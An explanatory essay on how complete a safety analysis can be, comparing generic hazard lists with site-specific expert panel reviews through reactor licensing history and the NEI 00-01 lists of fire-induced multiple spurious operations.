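# Generic Hazard Lists and Site-Specific Expert Review: How Complete Is a Safety Analysis?

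## What a hazard catalogue is, and what it means for one to be complete

A hazard catalogue is a fixed, generic list of what can go wrong in a class of systems, such as nuclear power plants or chemical works. Engineers and regulators use catalogues in safety analysis, the study of how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it. Other analyses start with specialists who study one specific system, and many combine the two approaches. Developers of AI systems now also test their systems against fixed lists of hazards.

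Whichever way the analysts begin, they examine only scenarios that somebody has thought of. If a scenario is not on their list, nobody calculates how it would unfold or designs a safeguard against it, although a safeguard meant for something else may help. The estimate of total risk also omits that scenario, so it is too low, and readers cannot tell by how much. Completeness is the degree to which the analysis covers the scenarios that matter to the risk.

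### The terms, applied to one small plant

A laundry might heat its water in a gas-fired tank in the basement. A thermostat turns the burner off when the water is hot enough. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve opens and lets water out onto the floor.

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, such as hot water under pressure or the gas supply. A hazard is different from a risk. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the example of an ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone but a great risk in a rowing boat and a small one in a liner.

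An initiating event is the disturbance that starts a sequence of events and that the system must respond to. In the laundry, the thermostat sticks and the burner keeps firing. A scenario is one specific sequence that begins with that event: the thermostat sticks, the water overheats, the relief valve fails to open because scale has jammed it, and the tank bursts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "event sequence" for much the same thing. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) defines a sequence to include the responses that succeed as well as those that fail. One initiating event can therefore begin several scenarios. If the relief valve does open, the laundry floor gets wet but the tank does not explode.

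A trade association might publish a catalogue for all gas-fired tanks, with entries for overheating, gas leaks, scalding and flooding. A site-specific review is a search for hazards in this one laundry, based on its drawings, location and way of working, and it might find the drums of solvent that staff keep beside the burner. An expert panel is a group from several disciplines (here perhaps a boiler fitter, an electrician and the laundry's manager) that screens, extends or replaces the catalogue for one system. Screening means removing listed scenarios from further analysis and recording the reason. The NRC expects a technical reason that allows for uncertainty about the plant's design and operation.

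### Three ways for a list to be incomplete

Sometimes a catalogue omits a hazard. Suppose the catalogue for tanks has no entry for carbon monoxide, which a blocked flue could send into the flat upstairs. Checking the listed items, however carefully, will not reveal it. Reactor analysts were in roughly this position until 1966. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how experts reviewing two large plants, Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, recognised that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. The containment is the strong building meant to hold in any radioactivity. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then experts had relied on it in every case.

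A list can also include every individual hazard and still omit a combination of failures that causes harm none of them would cause alone. For example, a tank can burst if its thermostat sticks while its relief valve is jammed. A stuck thermostat does little damage while the relief valve works, and a jammed valve does none until the pressure rises, so an analyst who assesses each entry separately can accept both and never consider the burst.

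In the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the reactor lost its normal supply of feedwater, which carries heat away through the steam generators, and a relief valve then opened and stuck. Both kinds of event were familiar. *Implementation of Standard Review Plans*, a talk by a US licensing official (Schroeder, 1974), has an attached list of accident analyses that includes loss of feedwater and the unwanted opening of a relief valve under separate headings. But the President's Commission that investigated the accident found that licence applicants had to analyse only single failures, not independent failures of two systems or components, and at Three Mile Island several things failed. The missing combination was only part of the problem. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a report by auditors working for the US Congress, compared eight investigations, most of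 which also blamed poor design, training and procedures.

Wrong screening is an error of judgement in which somebody strikes an item off the list for a bad reason. The laundry's panel might dismiss flooding because there is no river nearby, unaware that a water main runs behind the basement wall. The best-documented nuclear dispute of this sort was about the scram, the emergency shutdown of a reactor. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, the NRC's predecessor), argued that a failed scram after an ordinary disturbance was much more likely than people thought. According to Wellock, such disturbances happened about once a year at each plant, and Epler put scram failures at about one in a thousand demands, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect one such failure every year.

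All four reactor vendors replied that the event was not credible, and General Electric put its odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Epler had allowed for common-cause failures, in which a single fault defeats several redundant parts at once. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the scram relays of a West German reactor in this way. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called General Electric's figure "nonsense", and experts in three countries put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The AEC did not let the vendors screen the event out, but the argument went on for another 15 years. People could argue about the event because it had been identified. When a panel screens out a listed hazard, it has to write down its reason, which later readers can challenge, but if a hazard was never listed, there is no reasoning to check.

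### Risk as a set of scenarios

The standard definition of risk makes the cost of an omission easy to see. For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … , (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

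To draw a risk curve from the set, the analyst ranks the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. Each running total is the chance of suffering at least that much damage. Here is the calculation for the laundry, using invented numbers, first with the burst tank on the list and then without it.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Damage | Chance of at least this damage | Same, without the burst tank |
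|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve opens and soaks the floor | 0.01 | $500 | 0.0111 | 0.0110 |
| Gas leak starts a fire | 0.001 | $50,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| Tank bursts | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The omission hardly changes the chance of minor damage, the part of the curve that an owner could check against a few years of experience. At the severe end, it removes the whole estimate. Leaving out a scenario can only lower the curve, so omissions do not cancel out as errors in the individual probabilities might. Another difficulty, which Kaplan and Garrick themselves point out, is that each scenario on a list is really a category. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, each with somewhat different damage, and an analyst who has studied one size has not necessarily studied the others.

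Kaplan and Garrick wrote partly in answer to critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*, the 1975 US report that first estimated the chance of a reactor accident by adding up scenarios. In their paraphrase, the critic objects that the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, and so will never trust the result, however careful the work. Kaplan and Garrick accept this as a point about risk analysis but deny that it counts against building reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. That seems right, but the analyses need not be equally incomplete. A technology with a century of accidents behind it has probably had more of its scenarios found.

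Kaplan and Garrick's remedy is to add one more line to the set, s_N+1, for all scenarios not otherwise listed. The list is then logically complete, and the critic's worry becomes a question of what probability to give this line. There is always one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet. Kaplan and Garrick apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to this fact as they would for a listed event.

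The strength of the evidence depends on how rare the event is. Suppose that plants of one type have run for a combined 1,000 years without an unlisted accident. If such accidents happened at random, on average once every 100 years of operation, the chance of that record would be e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, so the analyst can almost rule that rate out. The chance rises to 37% for a rate of once every 1,000 years, and to 90% for once every 10,000 years. The record therefore barely changes the analyst's initial beliefs about the rarest accidents.

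The clean record of the "other" category is also partly a result of bookkeeping. When an unlisted scenario occurs, analysts give it its own line, which returns "other" to zero events. The count would be zero even after many surprises, although many surprises are surely a reason to expect more. The method also provides only a frequency. Kaplan and Garrick do not explain how to estimate the damage from a scenario that nobody has described, and an engineer cannot design a safeguard against it.

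### How analysts look for scenarios

Four methods come up repeatedly in this field, and the NRC describes the limits of the first three.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design part by part and applies guide words such as "no" or "more" to each. For example, the team would discuss the causes and effects of "no flow" in the laundry's cold-water pipe and "more pressure" in its tank. Because the team examines each part separately, it may need another method to find hazards that arise from interactions between parts.

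Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components. The analyst lists the ways each one can fail (the thermostat can stick on or off) and traces the effects. The method works well for single equipment failures but poorly for common-cause failures, human error and harmful interactions between parts that are all working.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an undesired event to its causes, which are joined by "and" and "or" gates. An "and" gate can represent a combination of faults, such as a stuck thermostat and a jammed relief valve that together burst the laundry's tank. Bell Labs devised the technique in 1962 for the US missile programme and, as Wellock notes, illustrated it the next year with a household water heater. A fault tree still includes only the faults its author considers credible.

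Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that combines failures into scenarios and estimates how often each occurs. If the thermostat sticks once in 100 years and the relief valve is jammed one time in 100, the tank bursts once in 10,000 years, the figure in the table. Multiplying the two numbers assumes the failures are independent. If hard water damages both parts, the tank bursts more often than that, and analysts will miss this unless one of them considers hard water.

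### From imagination to lists in reactor licensing

The first reactor regulators had no hazard catalogue and hardly any accidents to base one on. Edward Teller, who chaired the AEC's Reactor Safeguards Committee from 1947 to 1949, later described its procedure in a passage that the NRC reprints. The committee asked the planner of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would make it impossible. The members then tried to imagine something worse. If they came up with a plausible accident worse than any the planner had discussed, they judged the analysis inadequate.

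This was a limited test of completeness, because the committee could check only for accidents it could think of, and it was looking for the worst one. Smaller, more likely accidents could go unnoticed. By 1959 Clifford Beck of the AEC's regulatory staff was admitting that nobody could define a "credible accident" objectively, and that "it is never entirely assured that all potential accidents have been examined". But he thought the search itself often made a plant safer.

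Lists came into use as the number of applications grew. In 1966 the AEC issued guidance with a list of example accidents for applicants to address, partly to standardise and speed up its reviews. A 1969 plan for a fuller review manual listed more events, including the failed scram. The manual, called the Standard Review Plan, appeared in 1975 with 224 subsections, according to the abstract of the NRC's *Standard review plan for the review of safety analysis reports*. Its chapter on accidents sorts them by what happens to the reactor: too much or too little heat removal, too little coolant flow, a disturbance of the nuclear reaction, too much or too little coolant, or a release of radioactivity from some other part of the plant.

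Schroeder, who helped run the project, said the plans would train new reviewers, make reviews more consistent and complete, and save time. The number of professionals doing safety reviews had grown from about 70 in the spring of 1972 to about 220 at the end of 1974, and many of the newcomers, though well qualified, did not know how the agency worked. Some 30 senior scientists and engineers wrote the drafts, with instructions to put down what they were already doing and not to break new ground. This was a sensible way to preserve experience, but whatever the senior reviewers had been overlooking in 1974 was likely to stay overlooked by reviewers who now had a manual to rely on.

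The draft *Reactor Safety Study*, released in August 1974, four months before Schroeder's talk, had already suggested that designers were overlooking something. Wellock recounts that officials had expected it to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The study instead put the chance at one in 17,000, and the main contributors were small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures, not the large ruptures that designers had concentrated on.

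The NRC reissued the Standard Review Plan in July 1981, partly to add a large number of new requirements, most of which stemmed from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Updating a catalogue in this way can pass on the lessons of an accident to reviewers who joined later. But the plan covers only water-cooled reactors. The NRC never wrote one for other reactors, because few people had asked for one and the possible designs differed too much. Its staff reviewed those reactors case by case, and since 2026 the NRC has advised applicants for every type of plant to start looking for hazards without a list.

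## How a generic list of multiple failures was built for reactor fires

For fires, by contrast, the owners of existing US reactors have adopted a list. Until 2009 they had no finished list of the failures that a single fire could cause together. They now have one for each main type of reactor, in Appendix G of *Guidance for Post Fire Safe Shutdown Circuit Analysis* (2019), from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. Engineers usually call the document NEI 00-01. The appendix lists multiple spurious operations (MSOs), in which two or more pieces of equipment operate without a command because fire has damaged their cables.

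### How a fire can open a valve

The control cable between a motor-driven valve and the operator's switch contains several insulated wires. One is always live. Another leads to a relay that starts the valve's motor, and has no voltage until the operator turns the switch, which connects it to the live wire.

A fire can open a motor-driven valve without the operator turning the switch. Heat destroys the insulation, and a live wire touches the wire to the relay. Engineers call this contact a hot short. The relay then starts the motor, which opens the valve. The live wire can also belong to a neighbouring cable. A hot short can start a pump in the same way.

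A wire in a burnt cable may also break, or touch earthed metal and blow a fuse. The equipment then usually stops responding. But in a circuit with no connection to earth, two such contacts with metal can together have the same effect as a hot short.

Whether a hot short does any harm depends on the pipework. In a pressurised-water reactor, a large tank holds water that pumps can add to the reactor after a fire. A pipe links the tank's outlet to the sump, a pit at the bottom of the containment, and two closed valves in series (one after the other) keep the tank from emptying into it. If a hot short opens only one valve, the other still blocks the flow, but if hot shorts open both, the tank drains into the sump. As with the laundry's tank, an engineer who checks each part separately will miss the combination.

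By contrast, a pump supplied through two parallel valves can still work if one closes, but not if both do.

In either arrangement, a fire can be a common cause of both failures. If the cables of the two valves run through the same room, one fire may damage both sets of cables.

### The assumption that failures come one at a time

On 22 March 1975 the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had the worst fire in the history of US commercial nuclear power. The NRC responded in 1980 with a rule known as Appendix R. It requires that one complete set of the equipment needed for hot shutdown (stopping the reactor and keeping it stable while still hot) remain free of fire damage, whatever burns. The rule mentions hot shorts but does not specify how many to expect. Boulden (2024), in *Insights From 44 Years Of NRC Fire Protection Inspections*, counts nine pages in the original rule and more than 19,000 pages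 of requirements and guidance written about it since.

Engineers filled the gap with the phrase "one-at-a-time", which no regulation defined. The NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Post-Fire Safe-Shutdown Circuit Analysis Spurious Actuations* (2005) describes two readings of it. Engineers at some plants assumed that a fire would cause only one spurious operation. Those at most plants allowed for several but assumed that operators would have time to correct each one before the next. The NRC had accepted both readings for specific situations at specific plants.

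In March 1997 the NRC told NEI that plants had to consider multiple spurious operations. NEI replied that analysts should consider the possible effects of a hot short one at a time, without adding up their consequences. It wrote that anything else would mean "complex and costly analysis" for a very small gain in safety. The NRC later pointed out that NEI had not assessed how much such cumulative failures mattered to safety. Meanwhile, plants were reporting more and more problems with these circuits, and interpretations of the rules differed so widely that the NRC suspended this part of its fire inspections from November 2000 until January 2005.

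In 2001 NEI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, set fire to cables of the kinds common in nuclear plants. When a hot short occurred in a cable with several wires, it had an over 80% chance of affecting more than one target wire. Spurious operations could happen together, or too close together for operators to correct one before the next. NRC staff and NEI concluded that the probability of this could be relatively high.

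The 80% figure applies only once a hot short has occurred, and only to wires inside one cable, whereas two valves in series may well have separate cables. Marion (2009), in *NEI 00-01, Revision 2*, a letter from NEI to the NRC, argued that separate cables seldom fail at the same moment. In the 2001 tests and a later series called CAROLFIRE, adjacent cables had done so only once, out of 120 cables by NEI's count. But each series had about 15 fires, so this is also about one fire in 30, which is less reassuring.

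The tank can drain even if the two valves open at different times. The longest recorded hot short lasted 11.7 minutes and most were much shorter, but a motor-driven valve normally stays open after the short ends. NEI had asked to disregard simultaneous hot shorts in separate cables only for equipment that returns to its normal position when the short ends. NRC staff wanted more justification, and NEI then dropped the request for equipment that a plant relies on for hot shutdown.

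### A rejected letter and an industry survey

The NRC's 2005 draft letter would have asked the operators of all US reactors to check within 90 days whether their analyses accounted for several spurious operations at once. A plant that fell short would have had to modify its equipment or apply for an exemption or a licence amendment. The same would have applied to plants such as Byron in Illinois, where the NRC had approved an analysis that assumed one spurious operation per fire.

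The staff set no upper limit on the number of failures. A standard fire analysis already assumes that the fire damages every unprotected cable in its area, so in the staff's view engineers should consider all the spurious operations that could follow and their cumulative effect. Taken literally, that would mean far more combinations than anyone could analyse. The Commission, the appointed officials who head the NRC, rejected the letter.

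The industry then proposed its own method, built around a list. NEI argues that a short list is safer because fire procedures covering every unlikely scenario would be more complicated, and operators would make more mistakes in the scenarios that matter. NEI also wanted plants to have to file fewer exemption requests. So it wanted the list to help engineers find combinations of failures and to limit how many they had to deal with.

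The owners' groups, which are associations of utilities with similar reactors, surveyed every plant in the US. They asked how far each plant had dealt with multiple hot shorts and MSOs in five kinds of work:

- the fire analysis on which its licence rested
- assessments made in response to a 2004 NRC notice
- evaluations that followed NRC inspections
- expert panel reviews, held for a PRA of fires or for a newer, risk-based fire standard called NFPA 805
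- any other work that had turned up a risky combination, such as a PRA of other accidents

The compilers put the answers into a table and drew up a draft list for each reactor type. Duke Energy and another operator, NMC, hosted trials of the guidance, and Exelon hosted a trial of the expert panel procedure. The first plants to adopt NFPA 805 used the drafts too. While trials were still under way, Marion (2008), in *NEI 00-01, Revision 2, Guidance for Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Circuit Analysis*, told the NRC that NEI did not expect significant changes to the document. The trials did reveal scenarios missing from the drafts, and NEI added them to the final lists.

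### What an entry contains

The tank that drains through two valves is scenario 15 on the list for pressurised-water reactors.

| Field | Scenario 15 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ID number | 15 | Place on the list, in the group about keeping enough water in the reactor |
| Scenario | Water tank drains to the containment sump | The unwanted result |
| Description | Several sump valves in series open spuriously | The equipment that has to fail together |
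| Notes | Why the water counts as lost, and which plants may be immune | Help in judging whether the scenario applies |
| Plant design | B&W, CE, W | The makers whose reactors it may affect: Babcock & Wilcox, Combustion Engineering and Westinghouse |
| Classification | "Important" | The valves are not part of the equipment needed for shutdown, but could defeat it |

According to the notes for this entry, fire analyses do not usually rely on pumping water back out of the sump, so engineers treat the drained water as unavailable. The number of valves that must open varies by plant. Some plants have a check valve, which lets water through in only one direction and would prevent the scenario.

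The classification determines which remedies a plant may use. The other classification is "required", which covers equipment the plant relies on to shut down the reactor. For an "important" scenario, the plant may be able to send someone to close a valve by hand, or use a fire model to show that no realistic fire would damage both cables. The NRC has given no general permission for either remedy in a "required" scenario, and the plant may need an exemption or a licence amendment.

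Of the three parts of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, the entry gives a scenario and a rough idea of the damage but no probability. It also does not show where the cables run, which differs at every plant. Engineers must trace each valve's cables and check whether a single fire area contains them all, and they often make mistakes. Boulden reports that many plants preparing a fire PRA still discover that their original analysis missed cables important to safety.

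### Revisions and regulatory standing

The final lists first appeared in Revision 2 of NEI 00-01, dated May 2009. The NRC endorsed that revision in part in an edition of Regulatory Guide 1.189, which describes fire protection methods acceptable to NRC staff. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* dates that edition to October 2009.

Expert panels at individual plants then worked through the lists, and their findings led to Revision 3, which NEI sent to the NRC in October 2011. Most changes to the list for boiling-water reactors were clarifications, but NEI also added nine scenarios. The revision record of the pressurised-water list, which ends in March 2011, shows four scenarios added and one deleted. NEI and the NRC agreed to suspend the review of Revision 3, so the NRC never formally reviewed it.

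Revision 4 of NEI 00-01, from December 2019, has the same lists as Revision 3. NEI added results from joint NRC and EPRI research on damaged circuits and removed a chapter on risk methods that the NRC had not endorsed. The NRC's *Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) announced a new edition of the regulatory guide, with updated guidance on circuit failures and a partial endorsement of NEI 00-01. The guide's current edition is Revision 5, from November 2023. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2023), this revision corrects typographic errors and does not substantially alter the guidance, so the endorsement is still partial. The guide does not change any plant's licence. The method applies to a plant only if the plant adopts it or the NRC makes a rule requiring it.

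NEI stopped adding to the lists with Revision 3. Until then, plants were supposed to report each new scenario to NEI and their owners' group, which could add it. Now, a plant that finds a new scenario shares it with the industry as operating experience, and every other plant decides whether it applies. The 2019 document therefore contains the lists from 2011, and engineers rely on operating experience reports for scenarios found since then.

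### What a survey of plants can find

The survey was a good way to share what staff at some plants already knew. Boulden describes a common error that auditors and inspectors have found. The pumps that add water to a pressurised-water reactor normally draw on a small tank, but most plants' fire plans rely on the large one. If fire closes the small tank's valves before the large tank's valves open, a running pump loses its supply and may be damaged. Some analysts had left out the small tank's valves. Scenario 10 on the list describes this failure, so staff at a plant that has overlooked it can now learn about it from the list.

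But the survey could collect only what somebody had already noticed, and engineers had done much of the earlier work assuming that spurious operations came one at a time, which the 2001 tests overturned. Most plants' licences were based on that assumption, and NEI acknowledges that circuit analysts had not traditionally selected combinations to study. The fire analyses behind those licences presumably contained few combinations for the survey to collect.

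Some entries in the list for boiling-water reactors can still be traced to individual plants. About a dozen each apply to only one plant, such as Browns Ferry, and most of these include the plant's own valve numbers. Engineers at those plants had evidently searched their systems closely. The list does not show how thoroughly engineers at other plants searched, or how many plants reported each of the more general scenarios.

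The nine scenarios added in Revision 3 are the best evidence of what the survey missed. NEI marks eight of them as applying to all types of boiling-water reactor. Either no plant had reported them or the compilers had left them out, and panels found them within about two years of receiving the first list. Not all are serious; in one, a cooling pump starts by itself and overfills the reactor until water enters the steam pipes, which could disable another pump, but NEI expects this to happen slowly enough for operators to intervene. Still, if an industry-wide survey missed eight scenarios that apply to all types of boiling-water reactor, it probably missed others that matter at only one or two plants.

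The gaps in the lists are hard to interpret. Under "process monitoring", which covers the instruments that operators need during a shutdown, the boiling-water list has one line, which states that no generic scenarios were identified. That could mean the hazard is absent or few people had looked for it. The same uncertainty applied to fires that prevent an emergency shutdown at pressurised-water plants. The survey had found no such case at these plants, but engineers had identified some at boiling-water plants. The pressurised-water list includes the scenario anyway, as number 39, with advice that each plant consider checking for it.

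A few other entries also go beyond the survey's findings, because they describe a general pattern rather than specific valves or pumps. Scenario 53 covers any combination of valves that could divert water from where it is needed. To use it, engineers have to follow every pipe that their fire plan relies on through their own plant's drawings.

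## How a plant's expert panel screens and extends the list

At each plant that adopts the method, an expert panel turns the generic list into a list for that plant. NEI divides the work into four phases: a pre-review, preparation for the panel's meetings, the meetings, and a final list.

The meetings take two to four days, whereas the pre-review can take weeks or months. The list for boiling-water reactors has 89 scenarios. A panel that met for four seven-hour days just to discuss them would have about 19 minutes for each, and no time to look at the plant's drawings. NEI therefore recommends that engineers screen the list beforehand and that the panel check their reasons.

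### What a plant may take off its list

NEI accepts two kinds of reason for removing a scenario. The plant may have neither the equipment nor anything similar, or a design feature may make the scenario impossible or harmless.

Engineers have to look for similar equipment because the list's column of reactor types is only a rough guide. Entries for the oldest boiling-water plants may also apply to a newer plant if it has pumps or valves that could fail in the same way. The column can also be too broad. For example, entries about isolation condensers, which cool a reactor by condensing its steam, do not apply to an old plant that has none.

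A scenario stays on the plant's list if only the route of a cable, the design of a circuit or an electrical protective device prevents it. It also stays if the plant relies on an operating practice, such as keeping a breaker open so that a valve has no power, or on an operator who would step in. The engineers then record the feature as the reason the scenario needs no other remedy.

The list includes scenarios that are impossible at present, because a later change to the plant could make them possible. In Scenario 15, for example, two valves open and a water tank drains into the sump. Suppose that at one plant the cables of the two valves run through separate rooms with a fire wall between them, so no single fire can open both valves. Ten years later, somebody wants to move one of the cables into the other room to make space for new equipment. If the scenario is still on the plant's list,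 with the separate rooms given as the reason it cannot happen, whoever reviews the change can see that it would remove this protection.

NEI sums up the rule by saying that a scenario stays on the list if a change to the plant's design or operation could remove the feature. Taken literally, this would keep nearly every scenario, since plants replace pipes and valves as well as cables. But the examples are mostly electrical or procedural, and a check valve in the sump pipe would presumably be enough reason to remove scenario 15.

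A similar rule applies to calculations. Engineers might show that a pump could draw the drained water back out of the sump, using equipment that the fire would not damage. If the original fire analysis did not rely on that route, the scenario stays on the list and the new calculation becomes the recorded answer to it. If the original analysis relied on two sets of pumps and a scenario disables only one, engineers can remove the scenario, but they must also revise the analysis so that it relies on only one set.

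An owners' group can also analyse a scenario once for many plants. Each plant must then confirm that the group's assumptions hold there, and its panel must agree.

### Finding candidates in earlier analyses

The pre-review team also looks for scenarios to add. One source is the plant's existing fire analysis, where engineers often dismissed a failure because other equipment would prevent harm. For example, they might have judged that a valve could safely open because a second valve downstream was closed, or that a pump could safely start because its outlet valve was closed. This reasoning was sound if only one part failed at a time. NEI tells the team to collect these cases so that the panel can consider what happens if both parts fail.

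Other conclusions in the old analysis depend on an operator acting in time. In NEI's example, an operator has 20 minutes to deal with a problem before the plant reaches an unrecoverable state, and a second spurious operation cuts this to 10 minutes.

Some invented numbers show how that could happen. A tank holds 20,000 gallons more than the plant needs, and an open valve drains 1,000 gallons a minute, so the operator has 20 minutes to close it. If reaching the valve and closing it by hand takes 12 minutes, the operator has eight minutes to spare. A second valve of the same size would also take 20 minutes to drain the spare water, so an engineer who checks the valves separately will approve the plan for each. If both valves open at once, the spare water is gone in 10 minutes, two minutes before the operator can close the first valve.

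This case is easy to miss because the second failure only has to make the first problem develop faster, without directly defeating any safeguard. NEI considers timing especially important when pumps start by themselves, because two or three pumps can overfill part of the plant much sooner than one.

The team can also use the plant's PRA to suggest combinations that are not intuitive. An ordinary PRA is poor at this because it ranks combinations by likelihood, and valves rarely open by themselves. If each of two valves independently has a one in 10,000 chance of opening by itself at the wrong moment, the chance that both do is one in 100 million, and the software may discard the combination as negligible. A fire that damages the cables of both valves makes the combination far more likely.

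Analysts therefore set the probability of every such event to 1, as if the fire had caused all of them, and run the model again. Combinations that need few other failures to damage the reactor core then rank highest. In a trial at the McGuire plant, analysts also assumed that an ordinary disturbance had occurred and the plant had lost outside power.

They then ran the model twice more, each time with one of the plant's two main sets of electrical switchgear out of action. They found cases in which one set of cooling-water equipment lost its power while a spurious operation disabled the other. Separate electrical supplies would not prevent this if a fire near one set of switchgear also damaged a cable that could cause the spurious operation. NEI concluded from the trials that PRA runs were most likely to reveal new scenarios in support systems, which provide services such as cooling water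 to other equipment.

A PRA can produce hundreds of thousands of combinations, far more than anyone can analyse, so the panel still has to choose. The model also omits some scenarios. Its builders may, for example, have left out a pipe with three closed valves in a row because all three would almost never open by chance. NEI warns that a fire can make this more likely, so engineers have to review the scenarios screened out of the PRA as well as those still in it.

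### The panel's own search

The panel must include people with expertise in six fields:

- fire protection
- the plant's existing fire analysis
- PRA
- plant operations
- the plant's systems
- electrical circuits

One person can cover more than one field, and the panel can call in others, such as a specialist in relief valves. NEI does not ask for anyone from outside the plant. Before the first meeting, all members receive training on the generic list, the plant's PRA and the cable fire tests, including how close together in time failures can occur. Substitutes need the same training.

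The panel starts with the generic list, checks the reasons for each proposed removal and asks whether the plant has similar scenarios of its own. It then reviews the plant's drawings one shutdown function at a time, such as removing heat or keeping enough water in the reactor. For each function, the members look for what NEI calls "choke points", places where certain failures would defeat the whole function.

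In a typical review, the panel traces every possible path for water on a flow diagram. For each path, members consider whether several spurious operations could make it fail and whether its failure could combine with a failure on a different path.

Many pressurised-water reactors, for example, cool the seals of their circulation pumps by injecting water into them and by running separate cooling water through a heat exchanger. Either path can cool the seals if a valve closes on the other, but if valves close on both, the seals may leak water from the reactor. This combination is already scenario 1 on the pressurised-water list, but a plant with unusual pipework may have others like it.

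System engineers can usually identify which equipment would have to fail, and electrical engineers can then check whether its cables run through the same fire area. A panel is useful because neither group could easily do both.

The panel often has to judge before anyone has done the calculation. For instance, members may think an open side pipe is too small to divert much water. NEI asks them to record this as an open question and have someone calculate the flow. If the pipe would divert too much, the panel has to meet again.

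Towards the end, the panel checks whether any scenarios on the plant's list would be much worse together, including those it has already dismissed as too minor to matter alone. Suppose a pump supplies 100 gallons a minute more than the reactor needs, and leaks through two side pipes would each divert 60. Either leak alone would leave 40 gallons a minute to spare, so the panel could reasonably dismiss both, but together they would leave the reactor 20 gallons a minute short.

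This step became firmer during the trials. NEI's December 2008 draft included a version of it in an appendix marked as discretionary, and let panels drop a combined scenario that seemed too unlikely. At a meeting in March 2009, NEI told the NRC that results from the trial plants had led it to add criteria for combining scenarios to the main procedure. The new text, included in the meeting papers, *NEI 00-01 MSO Identification Checklist* (2009), omits the sentence about dropping unlikely combinations. The 2019 edition adds a sentence about combinations of more than four components, but the sentence breaks off before explaining what to do with them. Presumably a panel may leave them out.

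In the last phase, the engineers compile the plant's list, name the specific equipment in each scenario and trace its cables. The panel also writes a report, which the plant updates when new information appears. A lesson from the first panels was to record every scenario they considered, including those they thought unlikely or harmless, and to explain why any were left out.

NEI still tells panels to send new scenarios to NEI and the owners' group, although the generic list is now closed. Before the list closed, a new scenario was supposed to be added only if the plant that found it could not screen it out. This kept trivial scenarios off the list. But if a scenario was harmless at one plant because of a local feature, plants without that feature might never have learned of it.

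### A Swiss plant that found nothing new

*Evaluation of Fire-Induced Multiple Spurious Operations at Leibstadt NPP* (Stoyanova, Zvoncek and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how Leibstadt, a boiling-water plant in Switzerland, checked its fire PRA against a draft of the latest US guide. The analysts took 47 scenarios, 45 from the generic list and two from a report by the owners' group.

They first set aside the scenarios that the PRA already covered. They analysed another 21 in detail, using wiring diagrams, plant inspections and questions to staff. Of the 47 scenarios, they judged 18 not applicable to Leibstadt and 29 applicable, and found that the PRA already modelled all 29. If the 29 include every scenario set aside at first, the 18 that did not apply were all among the 21 analysed in detail. The expert panel found no additional combinations that needed a plant-specific evaluation.

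This result is encouraging for Leibstadt. The US list includes many ways a fire could make a boiling-water plant unsafe, and the Swiss analysts had apparently missed none of those that applied to their plant. The result is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, or that panels at other plants would find nothing to add.

One reason is that Leibstadt had already done much of the search. An earlier part of the same project had examined single and multiple spurious operations in every fire compartment, both within systems and between them, and the review of the US list was a check on that work. A plant whose engineers had always assumed that failures came one at a time would begin its review without an earlier analysis of multiple spurious operations.

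The panel also seems to have spent most of its effort checking the analysts' work. The analysts sent members their results in advance and presented the method, some examples and the main findings at the meeting. The panel then approved the reasons for keeping or dismissing scenarios. Stoyanova and colleagues do not describe the panel going through the plant's drawings function by function to look for new scenarios, as NEI recommends. If it did not, the lack of new combinations is less surprising.

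The outside reviewer, an American expert, was one of the principal contributors to the US guide. The reviewer was well placed to judge whether the plant had applied the guide properly, and could draw on experience from other plants. But someone who helped write the guide may be less likely to notice what its list lacks. A reviewer who had studied fires at European plants without using the list would have been better placed to find those gaps.

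The detailed check covered only the compartments that together accounted for 99% of the estimated fire risk. This is a sensible way to save work, but it relies on the estimate. If the PRA omitted an important combination, the compartment where it could happen might have seemed low-risk and been left out of the check. The earlier search of every compartment makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

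Stoyanova and colleagues attribute the 18 exclusions to a mix of features, including electrical interlocks, cable separation, passive parts in the pipework, emergency procedures and the practice of disconnecting circuit breakers. Under NEI's rule, passive pipework may justify removing a scenario, but most of the other features would not. In those cases, the scenario should stay on the plant's list, with the feature recorded beside it.

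In one scenario, the two isolation valves in the system that cleans the reactor's water open by themselves, and reactor water drains away. The analysts judged this improbable. They found that the two valves' control cables were well separated everywhere except in the main control room. A fire there could send water to the turbine condenser only if four valves opened in the right order, and an interlock would keep one of the valves on that route closed. The judgment may well be correct, but it depends on cable routes and a circuit design that the plant could change.

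In another scenario, the pumps that recirculate water inside the reactor restart after a fire, which could hinder the supply of cooling water. The plant's experts again pointed to circuit design, replying that nothing starts these pumps automatically and that protective circuits would stop them if they did start. This scenario is one of the nine that NEI added to the list in Revision 3, so Leibstadt did check at least one of the later discoveries.

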